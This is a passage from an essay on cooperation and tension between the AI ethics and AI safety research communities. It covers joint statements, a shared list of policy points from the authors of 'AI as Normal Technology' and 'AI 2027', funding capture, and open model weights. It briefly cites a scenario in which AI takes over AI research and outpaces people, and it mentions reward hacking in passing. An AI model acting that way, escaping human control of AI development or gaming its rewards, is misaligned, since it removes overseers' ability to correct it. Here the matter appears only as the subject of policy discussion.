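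On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

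That range is defined by how fast people want to build AI, so we can't infer much from it about whether people from AI ethics took part. Someone from AI ethics could easily agree that a company shouldn't certify its own safety, and some may have signed. The statement united people who disagree about nearly everything else, but it is too recent to have had a measurable effect on Anthropic.

In November 2025, Asterisk magazine published a smaller but more detailed agreement, a list of points shared by authors from two rival groups. That April, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors had published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes far more capable than people.

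They agreed, among other things, that:

- AI would be at least as important as the internet.
- Alignment was unsolved, so AI shouldn't control critical systems.
- Companies should be more transparent, and outsiders should audit them.
- Governments needed more staff who understood the industry.
- A secret, rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be bad, and governments should watch for it.

The two groups also agreed that AI would be a normal technology before "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI built and deployed in the near future would not be. They still disagreed about how soon that might happen. Like their agreement on auditing, this shared view allowed them to discuss policy without first settling the forecast.

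This wasn't an agreement between AI ethics and AI safety as fields. Narayanan has long worked in AI ethics and co-wrote a textbook on fairness with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, who started the Montreal workshop. But he and Kapoor also come from computer science, and their essay is mainly about how quickly technologies spread. Many AI ethics researchers would emphasise power, labour and discrimination more, and some would object to calling AI normal at all.

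### What they exchanged

The table sorts these cases by what people had to do together.

| Case | Kind | What people exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| IASEAI conferences | Recurring event | Talks, reviews and some evaluation methods |
| Trials of chatbots' influence | Closest to lasting joint work | An experimental method that serves both fields' questions |
| Fairness workshop on alignment | Single event | AI safety's methods, as a subject for fairness research |
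| Opposition to federal limits | Coalition against a common opponent | Signatures and political support |
| Superintelligence statement | Single event, with little visible part for AI ethics | Signatures |
| Statement on Anthropic | Coalition against a common opponent | Signatures |
| "Normal technology" and "AI 2027" | Single event | Definitions and a list of policies |

The coalitions produced the clearest result, but the campaigners didn't have to learn each other's methods. A civil rights lawyer could help defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws without knowing what reward hacking is. If Congress dropped the ban, most of the groups would have no further reason to meet.

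Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety have begun to develop a shared vocabulary. "Alignment" now appears in AI ethics venues. A 2025 AIES poster, for instance, argued for decentralising the alignment of language models and giving more people a part in it. "Sociotechnical" has moved into AI safety. Linguists would call this shared vocabulary a jargon, the early, unstable stage of a contact language. The two forecasting teams got further on one point, using the term "strong AGI" to work out exactly where they disagreed.

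A creole, meaning a full shared language between the two fields, would need people who learned it from the start of their training. The joint PhD programmes that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose could produce such people if students had to satisfy supervisors from both fields. Most people who now work across the fields trained in one and learned the other later.

### The case against bridging

Some critics prefer to stay independent. An AI ethics researcher who joins a company's safety project may get access to its models but need the company's permission to publish. Outsiders can reject the idea that the company should be building the product at all. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that confrontation can expose whose evidence people treat as authoritative and how money affects the debate. Friendlier cooperation may leave both unexamined.

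The richer field may also absorb the poorer one. If a fairness laboratory runs short of money and accepts a grant for alignment, it can keep studying discrimination as a convenient model of how AI systems learn the wrong thing. It will find it harder to study compensation for people whom a system has already harmed, because that does little for alignment. After a few such grants, the laboratory may still use the word "fairness" but study different questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a related danger, that people will cite the other field's concerns as cover without changing what they do.

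AI safety researchers also have reasons to be cautious about joining a broad coalition. Their partners may expect them to support causes they consider less urgent, or the association may make their own concern look partisan. People who dislike the other signatories could then be less willing to support a warning about loss of control.

The two fields can cooperate without merging. Stix and Maas think diversity is generally good for a scientific community, and they want agreements tied to specific policies. Two groups can design a test together, publish separate interpretations and keep their own funders. They can also write down in advance when each may withdraw. Staying apart also has drawbacks, since researchers reinvent each other's methods and legislators may treat a divided community as just another set of interest groups.

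This is a good reply to the worry about independence if both sides are able to leave. It is less convincing about absorption, because a laboratory that depends on one grant can't easily leave. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask how to design "funding-neutral spaces", but they don't say who would pay for them.

Researchers in the two fields want incompatible things on some questions, such as whether developers should publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once the weights are published, anyone can download and modify the model. AI safety researchers mostly worry about misuse, and AI ethics researchers about who controls AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an argument by Kapoor and two co-authors that open models are probably essential to protect people if a company changes its strategy.

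Companies could give approved researchers access without releasing the weights, which would help both kinds of auditor and reduce the risk of misuse. But the company would still choose the researchers, and everyone else would still depend on it. This compromise largely favours AI safety's side of the argument, and it would be more honest for a coalition to leave openness out of its agreement than to pretend otherwise. A company that withholds the weights can also release them later, but it cannot take back copies once people have them.
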